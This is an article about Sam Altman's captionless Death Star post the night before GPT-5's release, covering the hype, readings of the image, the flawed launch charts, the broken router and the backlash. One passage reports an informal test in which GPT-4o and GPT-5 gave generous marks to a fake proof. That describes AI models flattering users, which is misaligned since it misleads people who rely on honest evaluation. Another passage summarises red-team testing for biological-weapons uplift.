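# Sam Altman's Death Star post before the launch of GPT-5

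## The build-up to GPT-5 and the post of 6 August 2025

On the evening of 6 August 2025, US time, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, posted a picture of the Death Star on X without a caption. The Death Star is the moon-sized battle station in the Star Wars films that can destroy a planet. The next morning OpenAI released GPT-5, which its users had been waiting for since 2023. Many people had read the picture as a promise of a huge leap in ability. When GPT-5 seemed to them a modest step, the post became a common example of AI companies overselling.

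### The picture and its date

TechRadar's *OpenAI GPT-5 launch live*, a running blog of the launch, embeds the post and describes the Death Star as "rising menacingly from behind a planet". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his essay *GPT-5*, identified the image as a screen grab from *Rogue One*, the 2016 film about the theft of the station's plans. Altman did not mention OpenAI, a model or a date in the post, but followers could infer them from the context. OpenAI's account had already announced a "LIVE5TREAM", with a 5 in place of the S, for Thursday at 10 am Pacific time. In his next post, Altman told followers that the livestream would be "longer than usual, around an hour" and that there was a lot to show, but he still did not say what it was about.

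Some accounts date the picture to 7 August, as does the stamp on TechRadar's embedded copy, because of time zones. Altman posted the picture before a follow-up that mentioned "our livestream tomorrow". The livestream took place on Thursday 7 August, so it was still the 6th in California when he wrote the follow-up. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Teases OpenAI GPT-5 Release With Cryptic ‘Death Star’ Post* (2025) also carries the time 12:15 pm on 7 August in India, which was 11:45 pm on the 6th in California. If TechRadar's stamp follows London time or UTC, Altman posted the picture no earlier than 4 pm Californian time, between ten and eighteen hours before the launch. This fits Hayden Field's account in *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (2025) that he posted it the night before the livestream.

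Two days after the launch, Marcus said the post had almost six million views, which is a lot for a picture with no words. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so the number of people who saw it was smaller.

People who follow the AI industry call this vagueposting, which means hinting at big news on social media without saying anything that can be checked. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opened his review of the model with the Death Star and asked OpenAI's staff to stop vagueposting. Altman had done it before. In September 2023, as Marcus recalls, he joked that "AGI has been achieved internally". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do most of the intellectual or economically valuable work that people can do, and OpenAI's stated aim is to build it. The joke worked because some readers thought it might be true. The Death Star post relied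 on the same readiness to believe, which by August 2025 had been encouraged by use of the name GPT-5 for more than two years.

### Why the number 5 carried a promise

Altman co-founded OpenAI and became its chief executive in 2019. The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* reports that this drew little attention at the time. Silicon Valley noticed the research the company published, but almost nobody else did. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that became one of the fastest-growing apps ever, and a large public began to follow closely what Altman wrote.

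ChatGPT was built on a series of models called GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". These are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI rarely gave a model a new whole number. GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, while smaller improvements had names such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI also had a separate line of reasoning models, including o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

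A new whole number in a GPT model's name had come to mean a large improvement, and the earlier improvements had been real. Even Marcus, a long-standing critic of these models, writes that people widely saw GPT-3 as a radical advance over GPT-2, and GPT-4 as a radical advance over GPT-3. Reuters' *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release* (2025) gives the example that most shaped the public's view of GPT-4: GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10% on a bar exam, the test for American lawyers, and GPT-4 passed a simulated one in the top 10%. After that, and before there was a product called GPT-5, people used the name as a stand-in when they speculated about the next generation of AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*.

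The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, later traced part of the backlash to this. He argued that the model continued a steady, incremental improvement, but OpenAI had called it "5" rather than, say, 4.6. The newsletter Understanding AI also compared the model with the dramatic breakthrough people expected from the name. Both were writing after the launch, when it is easy to explain a disappointment, but investors were talking this way beforehand too. Navin Chaddha of the venture capital fund Mayfield, which had no stake in OpenAI, told Reuters that the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had created "an enormous amount of anticipation". He hoped GPT-5 would take AI beyond chat, to carrying out whole tasks on its own.

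The long wait added to the anticipation. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In July the company applied for a trademark on the name, and in November he confirmed to the Financial Times that work on the model was under way. By March 2024 technology sites were reporting rumours of a launch that year, but GPT-5 did not come out in 2024. *OpenAI’s most capable AI model, GPT-5, may be coming in August*, a news article from July 2025, concludes that OpenAI had saved the name for a later release. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, by Ian Krietzberg (2025), notes that the model took longer than people expected. Even so, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, a shorter gap than the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But many more people were waiting for GPT-5, whereas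 hardly anyone outside the field had been waiting for GPT-4.

### Orion, the GPT-5 that became GPT-4.5

According to The Information, a technology news site with sources inside OpenAI, the company spent much of the second half of 2024 developing a model code-named Orion, which it intended to release as GPT-5. The effort failed to produce a better model, and OpenAI instead released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025.

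Altman described GPT-4.5 as a "giant, expensive model". Developers paid $75 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million tokens of output, fifteen times the price. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud company Box, told Axios that GPT-4.5 was about 20% better than GPT-4o on some tasks, such as extracting information from large sets of data. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from developers in July.

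The Information relied on unnamed sources for its account of Orion as a failed GPT-5, but OpenAI's public actions fit that account well. OpenAI would probably not have named the model GPT-4.5 and started to withdraw it within two months if it had believed the model was the successor to GPT-4.

According to Reuters, GPT-4 owed its leap to scaling, which means training models with more computing power and data, and OpenAI hoped that more scaling would keep producing better models. But it ran short of data, because language models learn from text scraped from the whole internet and there is no comparable second source. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had pointed out in 2024 that computing power was growing but the amount of data was not. The very large training runs also used so much hardware that failures became more likely, and researchers might not know how good a model was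 until the end of a run that lasted months.

OpenAI had meanwhile found another way to get better answers, called test-time compute, which means using more processing power when the model answers a hard question, instead of only during training. Its reasoning models work this way. Early in 2025, Altman said that GPT-5 would combine test-time compute with the company's large models, and he admitted that its range of products had become "complicated". The GPT-5 due in August was therefore largely a merger of two product lines. Anyone who expected another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was expecting what OpenAI had attempted with Orion and given up.

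### Altman's statements before the launch

Altman sometimes tried to dampen the excitement. In January 2025 rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. OpenAI employees had encouraged them with teasers about the new reasoning models, and the writer Gwern Branwen had speculated that the company might be close to AI that could improve itself. Beatrice Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* that Altman responded on 20 January, writing, "Twitter hype is out of control again." He said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that fans should cut their expectations "100x". Three days earlier Noam Brown, a leading researcher at the company, had complained about "vague AI hype on social media".

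Altman evidently knew before he posted the Death Star how his followers treated hints from OpenAI, because he had written this earlier post to undo the effect of several. But that same month he encouraged the same expectations on his blog, where he expressed confidence that OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI in the traditional sense.

By the summer, Altman was no longer asking people to lower their expectations. According to a second-hand account in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI ChatGPT-5 launch live updates*, he said in a podcast interview that he had been frightened while testing GPT-5, and he compared its makers to the Manhattan Project scientists who built the atomic bomb. He also said the model had made him feel useless. The Economic Times had put that remark in a headline by 3 August, and wrote below it that GPT-5 was so smart it had spooked the man who started the AI boom.

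OpenAI staff dropped hints almost daily in the week of the launch. On Monday 4 August Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, wrote that he was excited to see how the public would receive GPT-5. On Tuesday Altman promised "something big-but-small today" and "a big upgrade later this week". The first turned out to be a pair of open models, free for anyone to download and small enough to run on a laptop or phone. The same day, according to BGR's *Sam Altman Seems To Be Teasing GPT-5 Powering OpenAI's Hardware*, he implied that an AI at least as powerful as GPT-5 would run on a device the company was developing. On Wednesday Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told followers that the team had been working very hard and that he was "excited for tomorrow", and that evening Altman published the Death Star post. Tom's Guide noted that OpenAI's other releases of the preceding months had arrived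 with no build-up.

### The early testers and the press briefing

On 6 August, the day of the post, Reuters published the impressions of two people who had tried GPT-5 under non-disclosure agreements. The model's ability to code and to solve science and mathematics problems had impressed them, but they thought the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI declined to comment.

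Two anonymous testers are limited evidence, and another was more enthusiastic. The Decoder's *Reports say GPT-5 could arrive in August with improvements in coding* cites an early tester who called the model a major leap forward in coding and reasoning. These opinions are compatible, because a model can be far better at programming without repeating the across-the-board jump of 2023. The Information, citing sources at OpenAI and at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had similarly reported that GPT-5 would improve on mathematics and code but would not match the leaps of earlier models. Like Reuters, it blamed the dwindling supply of good web text. Both news organisations, each with its own sources, reported that the step would be smaller than the last one.

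Rumours on X were more optimistic. One image gave GPT-5 a score of about 70 on ARC-AGI-2, a fixed set of logic puzzles for comparing models, on which many other major models scored below 5. Tom's Guide thought that score highly unlikely. Another image put GPT-5 above the human baseline on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that people still answered better than any model. Asianet Newsable's story about the Death Star post predicted a giant leap from GPT-4, then reported the Reuters testers' doubts a few paragraphs later.

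Altman gave a more measured account on the same day as the picture. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, dates his press briefing to Wednesday 6 August. He still made strong claims there, calling GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI" and likening it to a PhD-level expert. But according to Semafor's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it major upgrade from previous models*, he also told reporters that GPT-5 was not AGI and that it could not keep learning continuously.

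People could hold Altman to that claim, and it came with a limit, but it seems to have reached the public too late to temper the impression the picture gave. Goldman's article is timed at 1 pm Eastern on 7 August, when the livestream was due to begin, which suggests that OpenAI had asked reporters to hold their stories until then. Anyone wondering on the Wednesday evening what the Death Star meant could have read the two testers' comments in Reuters, but probably not Altman's own statement that GPT-5 was not AGI.

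## What people took the image to mean, and what Altman said

In the Star Wars films, the Death Star is a space station that the Galactic Empire, a dictatorship, uses to frighten planets into obedience. In the first film, from 1977, its commander destroys the peaceful planet Alderaan to demonstrate its power. Rebels then learn from stolen plans that a torpedo fired into a small exhaust port will reach the reactor, and a young pilot, Luke Skywalker, blows the station up. Altman's picture showed the station intact, but most people who saw the post probably knew the rest of the story, and they disagreed about which part he had in mind.

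### A powerful weapon that belongs to the villains

Zac Hall read very little into the picture in *How to watch OpenAI’s ‘longer than usual’ GPT-5 reveal*, a viewing guide that the technology site 9to5Mac published on the morning of the launch. He took it as a hint that "something big is coming", which he thought was undoubtedly GPT-5. His opening line, "That's no moon", comes from the 1977 film *Star Wars*, where the heroes mistake the Death Star for a small moon until they get close. If Altman had that scene in mind, his point was only that GPT-5 was bigger than it looked.

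Asianet Newsable, in a story supplied by the investors' social network Stocktwits, said Altman was probably teasing the model's "massive capabilities". It also called the picture an odd choice at best, because the station belongs to Darth Sidious and Darth Vader, the villains of the series. Investors mainly wanted to know how strong the product would be, and the story treated the association with villains as a lapse of taste, without considering that Altman might have intended it too.

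Others thought the picture was aimed at OpenAI's competitors. In The Atlantic, Matteo Wong took it to mean a model that would wipe out its rivals. Daniel Croft took a similar view in an opinion piece for Cyber Daily, *GPT-5’s arrival may mark a level up in bringing humanity down* (8 August 2025), though he added that the image seemed to cast Altman as the Empire, or even as Vader. This reading fits the industry that week, when Microsoft, Meta, X and Alibaba were all spending heavily to compete with OpenAI. It fits the film less well, because the Empire destroys Alderaan to frighten everyone else, not to eliminate a rival.

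Croft also worried about what GPT-5 would do to game developers and freelance writers, after staff at his publisher asked it for a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird and got a faithful one from a single prompt. He then took the planet-killing literally and wrote about the electricity and water that data centres use. His figures are hard to reconcile. He cites an estimate that ChatGPT uses about 40 million kilowatt-hours a day, and also OpenAI's statement that a prompt to GPT-4o takes 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, 40 million kilowatt-hours would cover about 118 billion prompts a day, or about 14 for every person alive. Croft was making his own complaint about AI companies, which doesn't show what Altman meant.

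### Candour about something dangerous

Adam Scholl thought the image was meant to be villainous. In a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his review of GPT-5 a few days after the launch, Scholl wrote that he did "kinda appreciate the honesty", since the more common strategy was to claim that Death Stars are built for Alderaan's benefit. He was mocking claims like OpenAI's stated mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He made clear that he appreciated only the candour and would rather nobody built a Death Star.

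Scholl was half joking, but some evidence supports him. Altman had already likened the people making GPT-5 to the builders of the atomic bomb. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as dangerous in at least one field. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, the company applied the safeguards it keeps for models with a "High" capability to help make biological or chemical weapons, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached that level. Nineteen testers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours trying to get past the model's defences. They submitted 46 reports, and OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a biological weapon, but said that a separate monitoring system would have blocked all three.

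OpenAI did warn people about GPT-5 at length, but in a technical document that few of its users would open. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) told the general public that the model "puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". A chief executive who wanted to warn people that his product was dangerous would be unlikely to do it with an unexplained film still the night before its release, so if the image was candid, Altman probably didn't intend it to be.

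### The exhaust port

Mowshowitz joked that OpenAI had built the Death Star "with exposed vents", from the classic story about why nobody should build one with exposed vents. He suggested that perhaps the lesson was instead that the dark path will forever dominate the destiny of anyone who starts down it, and that OpenAI had taken this for marketing advice. He also compared current events with the later films about the Empire's rise, in which a trade dispute leads to emergency powers, the killing of the Jedi who guard the old republic, and eventually the Death Star. In his version, the people in charge of safety lose their jobs along the way. He seems to have been criticizing the politics of 2025 as much as OpenAI.

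Marcus read the post as a sign of Altman's cockiness. He wrote that "more than a few people" wondered whether Altman had ever watched the film, and he explained that the Rebel Alliance blows up the Death Star.

In *Rogue One*, which Marcus identified as the source of the picture, the Death Star fires twice and works both times. The film ends with the rebels in possession of the station's plans, and they destroy it only in the story that follows. The film was a good choice if Altman wanted to show the Death Star at its most frightening, but it is an awkward source for an advertisement because it also reveals that the station's own engineer gave it its weakness on purpose.

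Both critics were writing after the launch. By then, Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 was good but not great, and Marcus thought it was barely better than Grok 4, a rival model from Elon Musk's xAI. They were using the end of the film to describe what they believed had just happened to OpenAI, and they would probably have emphasized the exhaust port less if GPT-5 had amazed them. Still, the problem with the picture was visible before the launch. Asianet Newsable had reminded its readers that the good guys blow the station up before the public had tried GPT-5.

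### Altman's answer that OpenAI were the rebels

According to Mowshowitz, Altman "later tried to say" that OpenAI were the rebels attacking the Death Star, not the people on it. Mowshowitz was paraphrasing, in one sentence of a joking passage, and he doesn't give Altman's exact words or say when Altman wrote them or whom he was answering.

If OpenAI were the rebels, the Death Star would have to be a large competitor. Google is the obvious candidate, though Mowshowitz does not name any company. The picture would then show a target and make no claim about how powerful GPT-5 was. At most it would express a hope that the new model could destroy a bigger company, which even quite a modest model could do. Everyone who took the post as a boast about GPT-5's abilities would have misread it.

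The circumstances count against this reading. When a company shows an object the night before it reveals a product, people assume the object stands for the product. To suggest otherwise, Altman needed to give some sign of the attackers, and a three-word caption would have been enough. He gave none, even in his follow-up. Hall, Croft and Asianet Newsable all connected the station with GPT-5, and none raised the possibility that it stood for somebody else.

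OpenAI was also an odd fit for the role of the rebels. It made the most famous chatbot in the world, and the press was describing the other companies as its challengers. According to Marcus, investors valued it at between $300 billion and $500 billion. In Cyber Daily, Croft recalled a similar muddle by Donald Trump, who had posted an AI-generated picture of himself with a red lightsaber, the villains' colour, and called his opponents the Empire in the same post.

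Altman's version has a little support. *Rogue One* takes the rebels' side, and Google was far larger and richer than OpenAI, whose staff may well have felt like the smaller force. Altman could have had this in mind on the Wednesday evening, but he did nothing to make it clear to anyone else.

Altman's answer was probably a joke. If he had wanted to correct a misunderstanding, he could have done so in his follow-up post that same evening. Joking about rebels was an easy way to back away from the role of villain without withdrawing anything he had said. He does not seem to have been retreating from his claims about the model, because he made some of his strongest yet on the livestream the next morning. Mowshowitz's phrase "tried to" suggests that he, at least, was not persuaded.

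### The complaint about vagueposting

Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's staff to stop vagueposting. In support, he quoted a person who said that, as an "ex-insider/current outsider", they were confident it put most outsiders off. The person apologised for breaking the news and promised OpenAI's staff that they could enjoy a launch without vagueposting, as they had before.

The apology and the promise suggest that the writer thought OpenAI's staff were hinting for fun without realising how it looked. Mowshowitz did not believe anyone involved was malicious either, but he wanted them to take the release seriously and would have been glad to see the livestreams dropped too.

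An OpenAI employee who saw the Death Star picture on 6 August had probably used GPT-5 for weeks, so they knew roughly how good it was and could enjoy the picture as an exaggeration. People outside the company didn't know this and had to guess from the picture how big the news was. Marcus reports that many people sincerely expected GPT-5 to be AGI. The picture can't have been the only cause, given two years of anticipation and Altman's other remarks, but it gave those people no reason to expect less.

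### Whether the post was a prediction

Checking the Death Star post as a prediction would require choosing an interpretation first, because Altman named no ability and no measure. He gave no date either, though it was easy to guess from the livestream. By contrast, traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, were betting that week on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August, a question with a date and a definite set of possible answers. For Wong and Croft, the test of the post would be whether competitors suffered, and for Scholl, whether GPT-5 was dangerous. A model could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. On Altman's own account, he had made no claim about GPT-5's abilities that anyone could test.

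Unlike the image, the claims that Altman and OpenAI made in words could be tested, though some were more likely to prove false than others. In 2024, according to Windows Central, Altman promised "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be smarter than GPT-4. Anyone could check that, but it would have been very surprising if it were false. On its launch page, OpenAI went further and claimed state-of-the-art performance in coding, mathematics, writing, health and visual perception. Outsiders can test this by giving GPT-5 and its rivals the same questions and comparing the scores.

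On the livestream, Altman said that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student and GPT-4o perhaps like a college student, while GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". This claim is less precise than a test score, since no standard exam covers that level and nobody has a doctorate in everything. People could still find evidence against it, and they started immediately. Marcus pointed to chess, where GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules, and to an image task on which he was pretty sure that most mechanical engineers with a PhD, and anybody working in a bike shop, would have done better. A defender could reply that "anything" was a figure of speech, but they would still be arguing about what GPT-5 could do. Further tests could bring the two sides closer together on that question, but could not settle whether GPT-5 was a Death Star.

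Marcus had also predicted that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable, and after the launch he called this the prediction he had got most deeply wrong. He could admit the mistake because his claim was definite, whereas Altman, who had posted only a picture, could say afterwards that he had meant the other side.

The post was closer to a film trailer than a forecast, so it makes little sense to count it as a failed prediction. A trailer can mislead people without containing a false statement, and it is fairer to judge it by what its maker could expect the audience to believe. Altman had already asked people in January to lower their expectations, so he could expect his followers to believe a great deal.

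## The launch of GPT-5 and the disappointment that followed

On Thursday 7 August OpenAI released several models under the name GPT-5. ChatGPT now had a fast model for ordinary questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose which model answered each message. It chose based on the conversation's type and difficulty, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. Until then users had picked a model themselves from a menu with names like 4o, o3 and o4-mini-high. At his press briefing Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess", according to Fortune (2025).

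During the livestream, Altman posted a running commentary on X, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Altman wrote that GPT-5 was "by far our most reliable and factual model ever", and that free users would get it too, with reasoning. Developers would pay $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, respectively a sixtieth and a fifteenth of what GPT-4.5 had cost.

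OpenAI also published test scores, including 94.6% for GPT-5 on AIME 2025 without tools, meaning that the model could not write and run a program to find the answers. In *GPT-5 de OpenAI*, Blanco (2026) checked this figure against the company's announcement. The AIME is a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. Each paper has fifteen problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly ever works. A score this close to 100% leaves little room for the test to measure any greater ability in mathematics.

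GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, as Krietzberg also reported on launch day. The test has 500 problems taken from real open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. "Verified" means that human programmers had checked that each problem was clear and solvable.

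### Wrong charts on the livestream

OpenAI showed the SWE-bench scores in a bar chart with incorrect bar heights. FlowingData (2025) pointed out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the one for 30.8%, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, had scored 69.1%, and GPT-4o had scored 30.8%. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without reasoning and 74.9% with it. A correct chart would have shown GPT-5 far above GPT-4o but only about six points above o3, so the mistake hid how small the improvement over o3 was.

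In another chart, which showed how often the models deceived people, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who thought the 50 should have been about 17. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* says the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was, but if the observer was right, the printed number made it look worse. Altman said on Reddit that his staff had got the bars wrong on one slide and the numbers wrong on another. Since one error made GPT-5 look better and the other made it look worse, haste is a more likely cause than an attempt to mislead.

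During the demonstrations, just after the presenters had said that GPT-5 hallucinated less, meaning that it stated fewer false things as fact, it repeated a well-known textbook error about how wings create lift. Mowshowitz also quotes a former professional presenter who normally paid little attention to OpenAI but watched because the chief executive "tweeted a Death Star". This viewer concluded from the errors in OpenAI's charts that nobody should trust the company, which Mowshowitz thought was an overreaction.

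### The fall in OpenAI's price on Polymarket

On Polymarket, a share in OpenAI would pay $1 if the company had the best AI model at the end of August and nothing otherwise, so its price roughly reflected how likely traders thought this was. According to Marcus, the price fell from 75 cents to 14 within an hour on launch day, which he presented as a sign of how much credibility OpenAI had lost.

The rule for settling the bet was narrower than the question. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner would be the company whose model had the highest text score on Chatbot Arena at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with "style control" off. Chatbot Arena is a website that calculates scores from the votes of visitors, who enter a question and choose the better of two answers from unnamed models. Style control corrects the scores for length and formatting. Without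 it, a model can gain points because voters tend to like long answers with headings and lists.

The contract measured whether voters would prefer answers from OpenAI's best model to answers from any other company's. It did not measure how much GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, and a model could get much better at programming without winning more votes in ordinary conversation. The contract also paid the same for a lead of one point as for a lead of a hundred, so if Google and OpenAI were nearly level, a small change in the expected scores could account for most of the fall.

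Still, the price of 75 cents shows that before the launch, traders thought OpenAI would probably take first place and still hold it more than three weeks later. They were confident, but they expected much less than many people had read into the Death Star. The traders who sold were right, because the contract for Google paid out. According to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*, one trader made about $100,000 by betting against OpenAI at 26.8 cents a share, close to what the bet had cost before OpenAI's price fell.

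### The broken router and the return of GPT-4o

On Friday 8 August, Altman admitted that the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" on Thursday, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some questions that needed the reasoning model had not reached it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Altman also promised to change how the router decided when to use the reasoning model.

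OpenAI had also angered users by removing its older models from ChatGPT for most people without warning. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users had built their work around a particular model, while others missed GPT-4o's personality. One user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" in a post that got 10,000 upvotes. Marcus mentions a petition by 3,000 people to get an older model back.

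Altman quickly gave way and let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. Futurism reports that he did so within roughly a day of the launch, although Platformer dates his announcement to Sunday 10 August. He also raised the weekly limit on reasoning messages for subscribers on the $20 plan from 200 at launch to 3,000. He wrote on X that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

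### Three complaints that ran together

By the weekend people were complaining about a faulty rollout, a colder personality and a disappointing gain in ability, often all at once. Mowshowitz found their reactions hard to sort because he often couldn't tell whether someone had used the reasoning model, the fast model or whatever the router gave them. OpenAI also kept changing the product while people were reviewing it.

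The charts, the router and the message limits were problems with the rollout, and OpenAI fixed most of them within days. They would have been embarrassing regardless of what Altman had posted the night before.

The colder personality was partly deliberate, since OpenAI had tried to make GPT-5 flatter its users less. In one informal test that Mowshowitz reports, Wyatt Walls gave several models a fake proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and asked them to mark it out of ten. Over five attempts, GPT-4o, the model people missed, gave it 6.5 on average, GPT-5 gave it 4.7, and Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave it 2. GPT-5 was still too generous. The complaint about its personality has little to do with the Death Star post, which gave no reason to expect a warmer model.

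The complaint most relevant to Altman's post is that GPT-5's abilities were disappointing. A critic in Fortune complained that, unlike the earlier upgrades, "Four to five was not noticeably better." The broken router may explain some of the harsh verdicts from Thursday, but it can't explain those that people were still giving the following week, after Altman had said it was working.

A better explanation is that few people used a model that was both new to them and much stronger. People who had never tried a reasoning model had the most to gain, but they were also the least likely to choose one. According to figures from Altman that Mowshowitz quotes, the share of free users using a reasoning model on any given day rose from less than 1% before the launch to 7% afterwards. The other 93% got answers from the fast model, which Mowshowitz thought was not much better than GPT-4o apart from changes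 to its personality. Among subscribers on the $20 plan, the share rose from 7% to 24%, but many of the keenest had already used o3, so GPT-5 was a smaller step for them.

### Good reviews from programmers

People who used GPT-5 for work received it more favorably. Platformer called it clearly superior to OpenAI's past models at coding and creative writing, often faster, and apparently less prone to hallucinate. In *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, Hayden Field reported that a version of GPT-5 led the most popular ranking of models for coding, with Claude second. The puzzle game she tried to make with it had a lot of glitches, but simpler projects worked.

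The software companies Cursor, Vercel and Factory said within a week that they had made GPT-5 the default in certain products, according to a CNBC report quoted in Geek News Central's *Sam Altman Says Open AI “Totally Screwed Up Some Things”* (2025). Cursor was not neutral, since its head had praised the model on the livestream. But making a model the default is a stronger endorsement than praising it, because a bad default annoys a company's own customers.

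Mowshowitz considered the lower rate of false statements the most important gain. OpenAI said in its announcement that GPT-5 made up to 80% fewer factual errors than o3. This matters a great deal to someone who has to check every answer, but it is hard to show in a screenshot. Axios similarly wrote that coding produced fewer examples likely to go viral than OpenAI's recent image generator had.

Examples of GPT-5's failures spread easily. Field lists several, including an insistence that "blueberry" contains three b's and a map of the United States with states called "Krizona" and "New Jefst". Some of GPT-5's defenders replied that an older model still generated the images. Marcus didn't accept this as an excuse for a product that OpenAI had presented as a huge advance. He also noted that GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which GPT-5 had been rumoured to score about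 70. Evans also saw no great leap, but wrote on 10 August that GPT-5 had put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks.

### The post as evidence of overselling

Critics soon used the Death Star as shorthand for the gap between what Altman had promised and what he delivered. Field mentioned it near the top of her article for The Verge and quoted an X user who said that "everyone shifted expectations" after seeing it. She also quoted Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who said the formal tests showed "small, incremental increases rather than anything worthy of a vague Death Star meme". Most people had taken the picture to be about GPT-5's ability, so Wildeford's comparison with the test results is fair.

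Dave Lee's column for Bloomberg made a looser connection. According to The Week's summary, Lee says Altman hyped the launch with the Death Star and claims of near superintelligence, then had to make an embarrassing rollback. But Altman brought back GPT-4o mainly because people missed it and had lost it without warning. They might have protested just as loudly if GPT-5 had been as powerful as the picture suggested.

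Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* went further and raised the possibility of securities fraud, arguing that chief executives were selling investors a vision they knew was out of reach. To support that charge, someone would have to show that Altman did not believe his own claims about AGI, and the Death Star post, a picture with no caption, is poor evidence of what he believed.

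Marcus argued that Altman had brought the letdown on himself, and that people might have been happy with another incremental update if he had not kept hinting at something enormous. Mowshowitz agreed that high expectations caused the disappointment, but he mostly blamed the name GPT-5. Altman was responsible for both the hints and the name, so Marcus's criticism holds either way. If Mowshowitz is right, though, the Death Star post caused only a small part of the disappointment, because it came so late.

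Mowshowitz also agreed with another observer, Siemon, that Altman tends to play down releases that are impressive relative to expectations and hype the ones that aren't. This is only an impression, drawn from a small number of launches. If it is right, Altman's followers should have taken the picture as a reason to expect less.

### Altman's dinner with reporters

On Thursday 14 August, a week after the launch, Altman and other OpenAI executives had dinner with a small group of reporters in San Francisco. Altman answered questions for hours, all on the record except for what he said over dessert, according to the opening of Alex Heath's Verge article, which OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco* reproduces. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he told The Verge, and Fortune (2025) repeated the remark on 18 August. The Rundown AI reports that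 he also said "screwed that up" about the removal of GPT-4o.

Altman could point to rising usage despite the bad reviews. Traffic through OpenAI's API, which lets developers build its models into their own software, had doubled in 48 hours, and ChatGPT was reaching new highs every day, according to Investing.com's *Sam Altman says OpenAI interested in buying Google Chrome* (2025). More than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, four times as many as a year earlier.

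The API figure is the better evidence for GPT-5, because developers could choose other models. Some were probably only trying it out, and the low price helped, but demand was large enough that Altman had to publish an order of priority for OpenAI's computing power. The figure of 700 million users is much weaker evidence. ChatGPT had gained nearly all of them with earlier models, and most were using GPT-5 because OpenAI had made it the default.

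Altman apologised for the rollout and the loss of GPT-4o, but he did not concede that GPT-5 was a small advance. He had called it OpenAI's smartest model and said the main aim was "real-world utility and mass accessibility/affordability", which is a reasonable description of what OpenAI released. On 15 August, the day after the dinner, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to make it warmer.

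## Whether GPT-5 showed that AI progress was slowing, and what happened next

In August 2025, several publications went beyond criticising OpenAI's launch and asked whether AI itself had stopped improving quickly. New Scientist reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and the title of a New Yorker article asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. The articles made different claims, and some have held up much better than others.

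### The arguments for a slowdown

Marcus objected to what he called pure scaling, the idea that scaling alone will eventually produce AGI. He described it as a hypothesis on which investors had spent half a trillion dollars, and thought GPT-5 made it "enormously clear" that it was time to move on. In his view, neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training examples and badly on others. He cited a new study from Arizona State University, which found that language models' step-by-step reasoning also broke down on cases unlike their training examples. He argued that this was why GPT-5 still failed at chess and visual tasks, as its predecessors had. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world. By a "wall" he meant real progress on some things and none on others.

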